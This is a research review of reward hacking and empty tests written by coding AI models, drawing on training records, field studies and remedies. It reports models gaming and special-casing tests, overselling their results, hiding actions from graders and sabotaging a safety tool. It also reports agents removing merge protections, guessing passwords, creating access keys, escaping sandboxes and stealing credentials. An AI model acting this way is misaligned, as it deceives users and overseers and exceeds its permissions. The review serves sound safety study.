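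Comparing models only on environments they all trained in removes much of this problem, but engineers may repair an environment between two training runs, leaving the later model fewer ways to cheat. Greater skill can also lower the rate, as it probably did in the independent experiments. The figures for rewarded cheating are less well controlled than those for false reports. They come from one family of coding environments, but the models didn't necessarily train on the same tasks within it.

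### How often the model mentions a grader

Anthropic also measures how often a model mentions a grader (the LLM judge or fixed program that scores an attempt) in its written reasoning when the prompt hasn't mentioned one. It calls this verbalised grader awareness. Opus 4.8 again labelled each transcript yes or no.

At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in more than half of its coding episodes that were above the median length, and the rate stayed fairly constant after that. Anthropic separated long episodes from short ones because length strongly affects the rate and the typical length changed during training. Without the split, a shift towards longer episodes would have looked like growing awareness. In environments meant to teach honesty and other good conduct, the rate was only about 5% at the end of training.

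There is no clear improvement from one model to the next. On matched tasks from 16 coding environments, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 mentioned graders about equally often. Anthropic chose those environments because grader awareness was high there, so the results allow a comparison of the two models but not an estimate of how common the behaviour is overall. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that grader awareness rose during training and was lower in deployment settings.

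A model can think about a grader without cheating, and Anthropic doesn't believe that most of the flagged episodes involve cheating. A model that expects hidden tests may take more care over unusual inputs, which helps the user. It may also work towards what it thinks the grader will check. If it expects the grader to look only for a test file that passes, the existence test for the discount function would be enough. Anthropic saw Opus 5 sometimes aim at the grading criteria it had inferred instead of the task itself, but didn't report how often. Anthropic described the effects of such reasoning on Opus 4.8's behaviour as modest and the trend as worth watching.

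Counting written mentions also misses some cases. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found a small number of training episodes in which the model considered a grader without writing about it. In one, the model was working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

Monitoring can also lead developers to undo part of a training run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model without these habits, and changed the training environments.

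### The audit of computer-use environments

Anthropic did not notice Sonnet 3.7's tendency to game tests until late in the model's training. It has since built monitoring tools, first a handful of classifiers and later an automated review of every environment before and during a run. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training for longer.

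During the Mythos 5.1 run, staff then found a larger problem in the computer-use environments, where the model works through a graphical interface. These environments offer many possible ways around a restriction. If engineers block the command line, for example, the model may still be able to run code from the browser. Early in the run, staff reading transcripts by hand noticed that some environments favored destructive actions. A few tasks opened on a login screen but gave no working credentials, so a model could make progress only by guessing a common password or, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys for itself.

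Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment in the training mix. About half either encouraged cheating or left a usable way to cheat, and the company withdrew them from future runs until it could improve them. But the cheating had already spread to other tasks. In new tests with unfamiliar tasks and containers (the closed systems in which the model works), Mythos 5.1 cheated in around 15% of cases, for example by searching for files with the answers. The 15% comes from purpose-built tests of computer use, so it isn't comparable with the 0.06% for rewarded cheating in coding.

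Anthropic had tested its new environments for loopholes before using them, but the older models it used couldn't find some of them, so an environment could pass and still have loopholes. It had also improved its checks over time without rechecking the environments that had passed earlier versions. Anthropic has since found that older models discover more of these loopholes when given much more computing time and suitable harnesses and prompts.

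The same reasoning applies to a developer's own test suite. If an older assistant never special-cased the tests or got round them, it may not have found a way, and a more capable version might find one, so the suite's defences are worth checking again when the model changes.

In a later post on its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that monitoring and reducing reward hacking in training both become harder as models advance.

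### Monitoring at other times and at OpenAI

Anthropic reviewed training data before it published these classifier rates, and its November 2025 system card for Opus 4.5 has a section on those reviews. The reviews of Mythos Preview and Opus 5 used a more open-ended method than the classifiers. A Claude model summarised the transcripts, and researchers looked through the summaries for anything surprising. For Mythos Preview, the sample was several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. For Opus 5, it was about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase. Claude models read roughly 400 of those episodes in full, and people checked the notable claims.

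This method is good at finding unexpected behaviour but less useful for comparing models. The training phase, sample size and model that wrote the summaries all changed between the two reviews, so a behaviour that appears only in the second may be new or may have been missed in the first.

OpenAI also monitors training, and it estimates that its monitoring now uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their recent problems with agents. In August 2026, OpenAI held back some large training runs while it set stricter safety and security requirements for the environments.

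Those accounts describe precautions and costs but don't give a rate of cheating per training episode to compare with Anthropic's. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation imitates use by OpenAI's staff, and the flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so the result can't show whether Astra games tests less often or writes fewer empty ones.

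## Tests written in everyday software work

Anthropic's pre-release tests and training records cover tasks that the company chose. Developers' own work with coding assistants leaves two other kinds of record. Transcripts of coding sessions show how often an assistant weakens a check or overstates its success, and pull requests on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, contain the tests themselves. Neither source yet provides a rate of vacuous tests for successive models.

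### Weakened checks and false claims of success

The research organisation Transluce (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real sessions. More than half came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, read each session and looked for two behaviours:

- Overselling. The model leads the user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session shows. A typical case is a report that the tests pass when the model never ran them.
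- Monitor evasion. The model weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission. This includes test tampering, such as deleting a failing test or loosening an assertion, but also skipping a required code review.

Under the judge's instructions, changing a test is a repair if the test can still distinguish correct code from incorrect code, and gaming if it can't. Adding a missing field to a test's sample data is a repair, while deleting the assertion that failed is gaming. A bypass counts even if the model disclosed it or later reversed it. It is severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code being deployed.

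The judge found monitor evasion in 14.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and overselling in 34.7%, with severe cases in 1.9% and 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.7% and 5.7%, and almost no cases were severe. The twentyfold gap in monitor evasion suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what. For instance, a session with no required checks can't contain evasion. One SWE-chat user, whose sessions contained explicit review rules, accounted for almost half of the severe cases.

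Monitor evasion also covers much more than test-gaming. In one severe case, a project required an approving review and a passing automatic check before anyone could merge a change into the main version of the code. The agent removed both requirements, merged its change and then restored them, all without touching a test. Transluce doesn't report the cases that involved tests separately.

Neither label would usually apply to a vacuous test. If a model writes the existence test for the discount function, runs it and accurately reports that it passes, the model hasn't oversold its work or weakened an existing check.

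Transluce also gives the SWE-chat rates by model, with the number of sessions in brackets:

| Model | Overselling | Monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 62.2% (37) | 25.0% (36) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% (101) | 10.7% (103) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.6% (487) | 11.5% (495) |
| Opus 4.5 | 34.3% (166) | 6.0% (168) |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.5% (3,741) | 16.0% (3,928) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.4% (46) | 12.5% (48) |

In the first column, the later Sonnet and the latest Opus oversold less than their predecessors, but Transluce warns against reading this as progress because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. Opus 4.7's low rate also comes from just eight sessions out of 46. The second column has no steady trend, and Transluce gives no rates by date. It suggests replaying the same tasks with each agent for a fair comparison.

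The judge could read the transcript but not the whole project, so it couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered. Agents often said that leaving tests out was safe because the failures were old or unrelated to their change, but they seldom checked.

### How often agents add tests

Pull requests are more useful for studying the tests themselves. Several research groups have used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) covers the roughly 33,600 of these pull requests that come from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a like). The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Codex's share rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, while Devin's stayed at about a third.

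The figures show that agents touched tests more often during 2025. They don't show which model versions did so, because these agents are products that can switch models without changing their names. Haque and colleagues didn't assess whether the tests were any good.

Projects that welcome agents may have different testing habits from those that don't, so comparing agents with people needs more care. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, dated January 2025 to April 2026. Agents had a detectable part in 18,375. Across all projects, 60.1% of pull requests with agents changed test code, compared with 59.4% of those without. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, however, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher with an agent. Agents also added tests more often than people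 did, but modified and deleted existing ones less often.

*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same projects. Agents left fewer code changes without a matching unit test, though Dautovi and Wu had expected them to leave more. The difference was no longer clear after they adjusted for size, linked issues and whether the pull request included tests, but adjusting for included tests removes much of what the measure is meant to detect. Their other three measures relied on an LLM judge. Across all four measures, the labels matched an agreed human reference in 4% to 60% of cases, against a target of 80%, and the two human raters also agreed poorly with each other. Dautovi and Wu conclude that such a judge partly measures how well a pull request is presented.

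### How much the tests check

In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) come closest to counting empty tests in everyday software work. They extracted 86,156 sets of test-file changes from the AIDev pull requests for popular projects and searched the added lines for assertions. In 80.2% of the sets, they found either no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that a value exists.

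That isn't a rate of vacuous tests, because the researchers saw only the lines an agent had added. An agent that tidied a well-tested file without adding an assertion would be counted in the weak group. For newly created files, where the whole file is visible, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The rest had weak assertions or none.

The categories also don't reliably separate empty tests from useful ones. "Weak" includes tests that only assert that something is true, but for the leap-year function, which returns yes or no, asserting that 2000 is a leap year fully checks that case. "Strong" includes any comparison of values, so the copied-formula test would qualify. The automatic classification matched human labels for 86.7% of a sample of 384.

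Banik and colleagues had no human-written tests for comparison. Studies that include them report better results for agents. Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with AI Agents*, compared tests in TypeScript projects and found a median of two assertions in those written entirely by agents and one in the others. But they counted only the tests present in each project's latest release, and people may have removed the worst ones before then. In one of the ten projects, developers had removed or modified all the agent's tests. The researchers also did no mutation testing, so they don't know whether the extra assertions catch more faults.

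Milanese and colleagues provide the best comparison, since it covers the most projects and runs into 2026. They asked whether each new test had an explicit check that could make it fail: an assertion, a check on a mock, or an expected exception. The odds of having one were 1.71 times as high for tests in agent-supported pull requests as for human-written tests. If 90% of a project's human-written tests had such a check, about 94% of the agent-supported ones would. Agents were also more likely to add assertions when they changed existing tests.

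This is evidence against the idea that agents leave out assertions more often than people do, at least in merged Java code. It is weaker evidence about the other forms of vacuous test, because the existence test and a test that asserts "true" both count as having an explicit check under this definition. A test that leaves all its checking to a shared helper function counts as having none, which could make human-written tests look worse if people use such helpers more. The human group may also include work by agents that left no trace.

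Mocks are another possible source of empty tests. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) searched more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest. The search looked for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and 94 of 100 manually checked results were correct. The higher rate is a reason to examine agents' mocks, but it doesn't show how many tests were empty, because the search didn't distinguish mocks that replaced an external service, such as a bank's, from mocks that replaced the function under test.

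Some tests never run the new code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran projects' tests with and without the agent's test changes. In merged pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agent's tests increased coverage of the changed lines in only 23 of 64 cases in Java (35.9%) and 136 of 605 in Python (22.5%). Some of the Java changes could not gain coverage because the existing tests already ran every changed line. This was rare in Python. About three-quarters of the pull requests without a gain added new tests that still didn't run the agent's uncovered lines.

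Such a test may check something else properly, so it isn't necessarily empty. But if an agent changes the discount function and adds a test for the sales tax, a reviewer who sees a new test file may wrongly assume it covers the change. Error-handling code had the lowest coverage, with 86% of the new lines in Java's error-handling blocks and 81% in Python's not run by any test.

### Whether reviewers notice

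There is little sign that reviewers consistently filter out empty tests before they reach a project. Banik and colleagues found that projects accepted 72.6% of pull requests with only weak assertions and 59.7% of those with several kinds of strong ones. The latter pull requests were much larger and came from more popular projects, which are harder to get into. After adjustment for size, popularity, the agent and other differences, the odds of acceptance were 28% higher for pull requests with strong assertions. Reviewers may value strong assertions a little, or agents that write good tests may also write better code.

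Review comments support the same conclusion. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) found that testing made up 6.53% of comments on agents' rejected pull requests and 5.44% on accepted ones, a small but statistically significant difference. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback for 67.9% of 654 rejected pull requests. In another sample of 600, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributed 38% of rejections to reviewers abandoning the pull requests.

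Fast merging may be part of the reason. In the Java projects that Milanese and colleagues studied, half of the agent-supported pull requests were merged within 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the others. In 0.6 hours, a reviewer can see that a test file exists and passes, but can't always work out what it checks.

### Practitioners' reports

Developers' own accounts are weaker evidence, since people write about memorable failures and rarely count the ordinary cases. Banik and colleagues cite three signed posts. Houston (2025) describes "test theater", tests that only confirm what the code already does. Flores (2026) reports test functions that run code without checking its output, and Bar-Zeev (2026) reports test suites that mock the module they are supposed to test. Hora and Robbes quote Kent Beck, a pioneer of test-driven development, who complained that a model would use a mock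 even when the real object was fine.

Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs compared successive models, but not the tests they write. In a guest article for *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026, he described giving models a short program that referred to a column missing from its data table. Rewriting the program can't restore the missing data, so a good answer points out the problem. According to AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026), GPT-4 handled this well in all 10 trials and GPT-4.1 in nine, while GPT-5 gave a plausible but wrong solution every time. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) reports that the older models tended to identify the missing column or add defensive checks.

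This was one task with few trials, on models that are now well out of date. It tested for hidden failure, where a program runs without an error but gives the wrong result. The models didn't write any tests, so the results can't show whether they would write empty ones. But hidden failures make empty tests more harmful, because a test with no assertion catches only crashes.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt's post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, partly inspired Transluce's study. He finds overselling less of a problem in OpenAI's Codex than in Anthropic's models, but considers Codex less capable on vaguely specified tasks. He notes that he often gives agents long, difficult jobs whose results are hard to check, which probably makes bad behaviour both more common and easier to see. He compares false reports across developers, not tests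 across successive releases.

### Changing habits, rates and totals

Even a long series of field data labelled by model version would be hard to interpret, because people give better models harder work, and the kind of work strongly affects testing. Haque and colleagues found that Codex touched tests in 55% of pull requests that added features but only 8% of those for documentation. If a team first used Codex equally for both, then moved to nine feature requests for every documentation request, the share of pull requests with tests would rise from about 32% to 50% with no change in the model. That increase is nearly as large as the actual rise across all agents in 2025.

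Instructions and harnesses change as well. Hora and Robbes recommend that developers put guidance on mocks in the configuration files that agents read at the start of a session. If a team added this guidance on the day it upgraded its model, it might credit the new model with a drop in mocks that the guidance had caused.

Complaints are also a poor guide because an empty test doesn't fail. Unless somebody reads the test closely, the first sign of a problem may be a fault that reaches users, which the developer will probably record as a bug in the code. A newer model that wrote more convincing empty tests could therefore attract fewer complaints about them.

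A fall in the rate of empty tests can also hide a rise in their number. Here is an invented example for one team:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written in a month | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that are empty | 10% | 4% |
| Empty tests | 20 | 40 |
| Other tests | 180 | 960 |

The newer model is less than half as likely to write an empty test, but the team ends up with twice as many empty tests. At these rates, the total would fall only if the newer model wrote fewer than 500 tests, two and a half times the older model's output. The team can use the rate to judge how far to trust any one passing test, and the total to see how many empty tests it has to find and fix. Neither number measures how much of the code has a real check, since the 960 other tests might all cover the same few functions.

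Growth on this scale is realistic. Based on monthly figures from Haque and colleagues, there were about 130 agent pull requests with test changes in January 2025 and about 6,800 in July. Most of the increase came from products that were new to the data. Only Devin appears in January, and Codex accounted for more than two-thirds of all the July pull requests. To keep the total number of empty tests steady over those six months, agents would have had to cut the average number per pull request with test changes by about 98%.

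## What raised and lowered the rates

Training is the most likely source of much of the test-gaming in the earlier experiments, and researchers can watch small models learn it. Experiments on small models are also the best way to check a remedy, because researchers can change only one thing between two training runs. Successive releases differ in many ways, so when a published hack rate falls, the cause is seldom obvious.

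### How a reward for passing tests teaches cheating

Reinforcement learning on code rewards attempts that pass tests, regardless of how the model got them to pass. In the coding environment that Wong and colleagues built, an attempt gets a reward of 3.0 if it passes the tests and 0.5 if the code compiles. The model tries each problem 16 times, and training makes the attempts that score above the average of the 16 more likely.

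Suppose a problem is too hard for the model. Of 16 attempts, 15 are honest and compile but fail the tests, scoring 0.5 each. The other happens to replace the function that runs the tests with one that does nothing, and it scores 3.5. The average is about 0.69, so training strongly favours the trick. Without the trick, all 16 attempts would have scored 0.5, and training would have favoured none of them. Now suppose the problem is easier and 12 of the other 15 attempts solve it honestly. The average rises to about 2.94, so training favours the trick much less, and favours the honest solutions just as much as the trick. This fits a finding by Wong and colleagues that adding easier problems to the training could reduce reward hacking.

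*Steering RL Training*, a 2025 post about an earlier version of this experiment, reports that Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers before training. In every run, it learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, 79% of its answers passed only the test function it had written itself and failed the real tests. Another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the test function. In some runs that second group shrank towards the end, presumably because solving the problem no longer increased the reward.

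Many of the replacement functions were empty tests. Some returned immediately, some printed values without checking them, and some used a comparison that never raised an error. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to write empty tests that it almost never wrote before. But the prompt asked for a solution, not for tests, and the model wrote these functions to avoid the tests it was given. It might not write empty tests for a developer who asked it for a test suite.

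The problem also appears in much larger models. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a training run for a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The model found two tricks that worked in nearly all of its training environments, and its hack rate jumped each time it found one.

Models differ in how readily they pick up such habits. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes building about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen 3 models learned to exploit these loopholes very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for them. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of cheating and tested them on new kinds of loophole, without mentioning cheating in the prompt. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of these, and Qwen 3 32B less than 5%. A release built on a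 different base model could therefore cheat more or less often than its predecessor, even after identical training.

### Rewarding the tests a model writes

A company can also reward a model for the tests it writes, and the rule it chooses determines whether an empty test is rewarded. In the earlier discount function example, the existence test accepts any result, while the fixed-value test accepts only 80.

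| To earn the reward, a test must | Existence test | Fixed-value test |
|---|---|---|
| pass on the correct function | full reward | full reward |
| pass, and run every line | full reward | full reward |
| pass, and fail when the minus becomes a plus | nothing | full reward |

If the reward depends only on whether tests pass, training pushes the model towards empty tests. Suppose the model works out the right expected value 70% of the time. Its fixed-value tests then get 70% of the possible reward on average, while its existence tests, which check only that a result exists, get all of it. Adding a reward for coverage doesn't help, because the existence test already runs the function's only line. Also running each test on a faulty version of the function does help, because the existence test passes whether the function returns 80 or 120 and so misses the fault.

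The rule has to check each test against both the correct and the faulty version of the function. If a test only had to fail on the faulty version, one that always failed would earn full reward. The choice of fault also matters, because the existence test can earn the reward if the faulty function returns nothing. The "correct" version must be correct too, or the rule can reward the test with the copied formula and reject the one with the fixed value.

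Several research projects use this kind of reward. *HarnessLLM* (2025) rewards tests that pass on correct code and fail on buggy code. It also gives 0.1 for inputs that make the two versions behave differently, even if the assertions miss the difference, so the existence test would still earn that amount. *MIST-RL* (2026) rewards a test only for faults that earlier tests in the suite missed, because rewards for total coverage encouraged models to write redundant tests. A second test that compared the same result with 80 would earn nothing. *Ockhamareto* (2026) rewards whole suites by their mutation score and individual tests by the additional faults they catch.

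These projects show that a reward can target empty tests directly. They don't explain any change in the main commercial assistants, whose developers publish little about how they reward model-written tests.

### Repaired environments and stricter graders

The most direct remedy for test-gaming is to fix tests that accept wrong code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how common such tests are by asking a model to write patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted one that behaved differently from the real fix. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote them for the same tasks, the average over three runs was 57.8%, so the measured share of tasks with a loophole depends on the model used to search for one.

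Faulty tests also let bad examples into training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on attempts that had passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts whose code differed from the real fix, and an LLM reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One attempt special-cased the tests by checking for their random seeds and returning answers from a built-in table.

Repairing a test is hard. When Rajan asked a model to write stricter tests, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the correct fix. An LLM judge then rated seven vulnerable tasks as repaired, but only one was. Running every new test on both the correct and the wrong code worked much better, producing valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. Rajan doesn't claim that training on the repaired tasks makes a model more honest.

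Stricter grading can cut the hack rate without changing the model, as it did in Thaman's experiment. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) repaired only the graders. According to Rajan, this reduced the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Fixing bugs during training can also change the model, because the tricks that relied on them are no longer rewarded. In the OpenAI run, staff patched the bugs behind each of the two tricks, and the hack rate fell sharply both times. This is good evidence that the patches worked against those tricks, but the model might still exploit a similar loophole elsewhere.

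### Blocked access to known answers

Many training tasks come from real bugs that somebody has already fixed, so the answer may be in the project's history or on the web. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that kept finding it. The team removed the links to the original project and deleted later changes from the history, but as training continued, the model learned to reconnect the project to GitHub or download the history again. The team then blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the model that the action was prohibited. It kept internet access on because cutting it off would have stopped legitimate work, such as installing packages.

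The team says this "effectively eliminated" reward hacking. They based this on manual inspection of the model's attempts and gave no rate or sample size. The rule would miss a copy of the fix at an unrelated address.

*SWE-Master* (2026) reports a more informative check. Its researchers blocked similar lookups throughout training, then allowed them in the finished model, and its score fell slightly. The researchers think the model had never learned to use its tools for such lookups, so its attempts were less successful than ordinary problem-solving. Blocking lookups during training may therefore keep a model from becoming good at cheating, even if it still tries.

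Other teams have found more places where answers leak. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models copied code from build folders and from installed copies of the same program. The researchers deleted these and restored protected test files so that tampering couldn't affect the final score. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) attributes cheating to future code changes left in the standard SWE-bench files. The team says it repeatedly confirmed that its own model didn't cheat after these changes were removed. However, the accompanying graph shows a different model, Qwen3-32B, and counts suspicious commands rather than successful cheating.

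### Penalties for detected cheating

Developers can block only the shortcuts they have thought of. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team examined an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, after closing several known leaks. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts and 47.3% for attempts that tampered with the expected test results. Retrieving solutions still seemed to help the model pass, while the lower rate for tampering may reflect that it is more common on tasks the model is already failing.

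The team then added a monitor that searched the record of each attempt for signs of this behaviour and reduced the reward when it found them. At intervals, a reviewing agent looked for new tricks and added them to the list. The hack rate here is the share of attempts that the monitor flagged, whether or not they passed, and a clean solve is one that passed without a flag:

| Benchmark | Hack rate, no penalty | Hack rate, penalty | Clean solves, no penalty | Clean solves, penalty |
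|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.5% | 2.1% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 31.2% | 1.6% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30.6% | 0.2% | 33.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 37.8% | 1.3% | 40.2% | 60.5% |

This is the clearest published effect of a single change on a developer's own model. Its main weakness is that the same monitor set the penalties and measured the result, so the model could have learned to avoid flags instead of giving up lookups. The overall pass rate is some evidence against this. Counting both flagged and clean solves, it averaged 68.8% without the penalty and 61.1% with it, whereas a model that had only hidden its lookups should have kept passing about as often. The monitor's published examples are all lookups, so the table gives little evidence about special-casing and none about vacuous tests.

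In smaller experiments, the results depended heavily on the monitor. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty based on perfect detection held cheating near zero, and the model also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Dropping the flagged attempts from training, without penalising them, left a hack rate of 0.9%. Realistic monitors also looked promising, but the researchers ran each set-up only three times. Wong and colleagues later ran each one ten times, with longer training and a different judge, and most runs with a simple penalty still ended in cheating. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did as well as or better than real monitors with the same accuracy, since a model can learn to exploit a real monitor's consistent mistakes but not random ones.

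OpenAI found that penalising a model's visible reasoning for thoughts of cheating can hide the cheating instead of removing it.

### Permission to cheat during training

Anthropic has tried an approach that accepts some cheating and tries to contain its effects. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment, which MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025. They gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to lie about its goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback improved its conduct in chats but not in programming tasks.

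The researchers then changed the instructions the model saw during training. Telling it that cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, greatly reduced the lying and sabotage, while strict warnings made them worse. The proposed explanation is that a model that special-cases a test with permission is only following instructions, but one that does so after a warning learns to break rules. Anthropic says it uses inoculation prompting in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect.

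Less lying and sabotage doesn't necessarily mean less test-gaming. *Steering RL Training* measured test-gaming directly, by giving Qwen3-4B permission to do it during training and withdrawing that permission afterwards. Some runs ended with low hack rates and others with almost complete cheating. The instruction that best prevented hacking also harmed the model's coding most. Permission during training is therefore a doubtful explanation for a lower hack rate in a later Claude release, though it may help explain better behaviour in other respects.

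### Instructions at the time of use

A warning that backfires in training can still help when someone uses the finished model, because the model is no longer learning from its actions. A warning nearly halved Mythos Preview's rate on impossible coding problems but made little or no difference to o3 in METR's experiment. Developers can still try one with little effort, without waiting for a new release.

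Teaching a model general rules or values beforehand seems to offer little protection against a bad reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied versions of GPT-OSS 20B that had been through character training, which is meant to give a model stable principles. These models were then rewarded in coding environments that allowed cheating. Character training did not prevent reward hacking on the impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench*.

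### Hacker-Opus and the limits of the remedies

To see what happens without these protections, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger (2026), in Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to do much more than game tests. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The starting model never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward.

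However, Hacker-Opus behaved well in evaluations that had no obvious grader and offered no high reward for misconduct. The researchers say it would be very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything was wrong. Good results on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a developer has removed reward hacking. Evaluations that ask a model to make a set of tests pass should reveal more, because they give it a clear target of the kind Hacker-Opus pursued.

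Qi and colleagues say the industry has no general solution to cheating, and they expect the problem to get harder as models improve. They recommend attacking environments to find loopholes, monitoring training records, and using inoculation prompts for any cheating those measures miss. The experiment doesn't compare these remedies. It also can't show how much cheating models learn in a normal training run, because the researchers chose environments that had loopholes. They regard the experiment as a plausible stand-in for a run without Anthropic's usual precautions.

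### Rival explanations for a lower rate

Even without any of these remedies, a new release can have a lower hack rate than the last. If the only reason is that the model can solve more tasks, the rate should fall on solvable tasks but not on impossible ones. Greater skill could still contribute to a fall on impossible tasks, because a stronger model finds its training problems easier. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that it would then learn less cheating, which would be a real change in its habits. Training the same model on easier and harder sets of problems, as they did, can isolate this effect.

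If a new version cheats less because it follows instructions better, it should improve mainly when the prompt forbids cheating. It might even cheat more than the old version when the prompt demands a pass at any cost. *Reward Hacking* reports rates that partly fit this explanation, since Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 on coding problems was larger when the prompt warned against cheating.

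A change to the harness's built-in prompt could also explain the fall. Suppose an old model games 30% of tasks in the old harness and its successor games 10% in the new one. Running the old model in the new harness would show which change mattered. If its rate drops to 10%, the new harness explains the whole fall. If it stays at 30%, the improvement comes from the new model, alone or in combination with the new harness.

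The hardest explanation to rule out is that the new version recognises when it is being evaluated. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that bases its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards. Such a model might leave the tests alone if it expects the grader to punish tampering, and cheat if it expects the grader to check only whether they pass, so recognising an evaluation could raise or lower the rate. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* compares Claude Opus 4's hack rate in runs where the model says it is in an evaluation with the rate in runs where it says the situation is real. But a model may recognise an evaluation without mentioning it, and the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. A better check is to use the same tasks and randomly vary whether they contain signs of an evaluation. If the new version cheats less only when the signs are present, recognition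 is the likely cause.

### Where developers have shown the cause

To tie a release's lower rate to a specific change, a developer would need to train the model with and without that change and measure both versions in the same way. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a named commercial release, with rates for both versions. These are the closest cases:

| Developer and model | Change | Evidence for its effect |
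|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen-Turbo | Penalty for detected cheating | Hack rates with and without the penalty, for an internal version |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Coder-Next | Blocked lookups | Training runs with and without the block, judged by manual inspection |
| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Flash | Future changes removed from training files | The team's statement that it found no cheating afterwards |
| OpenAI, unnamed reasoning model | Patched loopholes | Hack rate fell after each patch during one training run |
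| Anthropic, recent Claude models | Better environment checks, monitoring and inoculation prompts | Lower rates on some measures, with no separate test of each change |

Alibaba has the strongest evidence of a cause, though its best numbers come from a model that isn't a named release. For Claude, the cause is still an inference, because Anthropic made several changes over the same period, and its models also became more capable and, judging by Mythos Preview, more responsive to warnings. Any of these changes, or several together, could explain the fall in sandbox escapes from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. The possible fall from o3 to GPT-5 in METR's runs could also have several causes, and its size is uncertain. All five cases in the table concern cheating on assigned tasks, so none would explain a fall in the number of empty tests a model writes.

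## How to check whether a new version is better or worse

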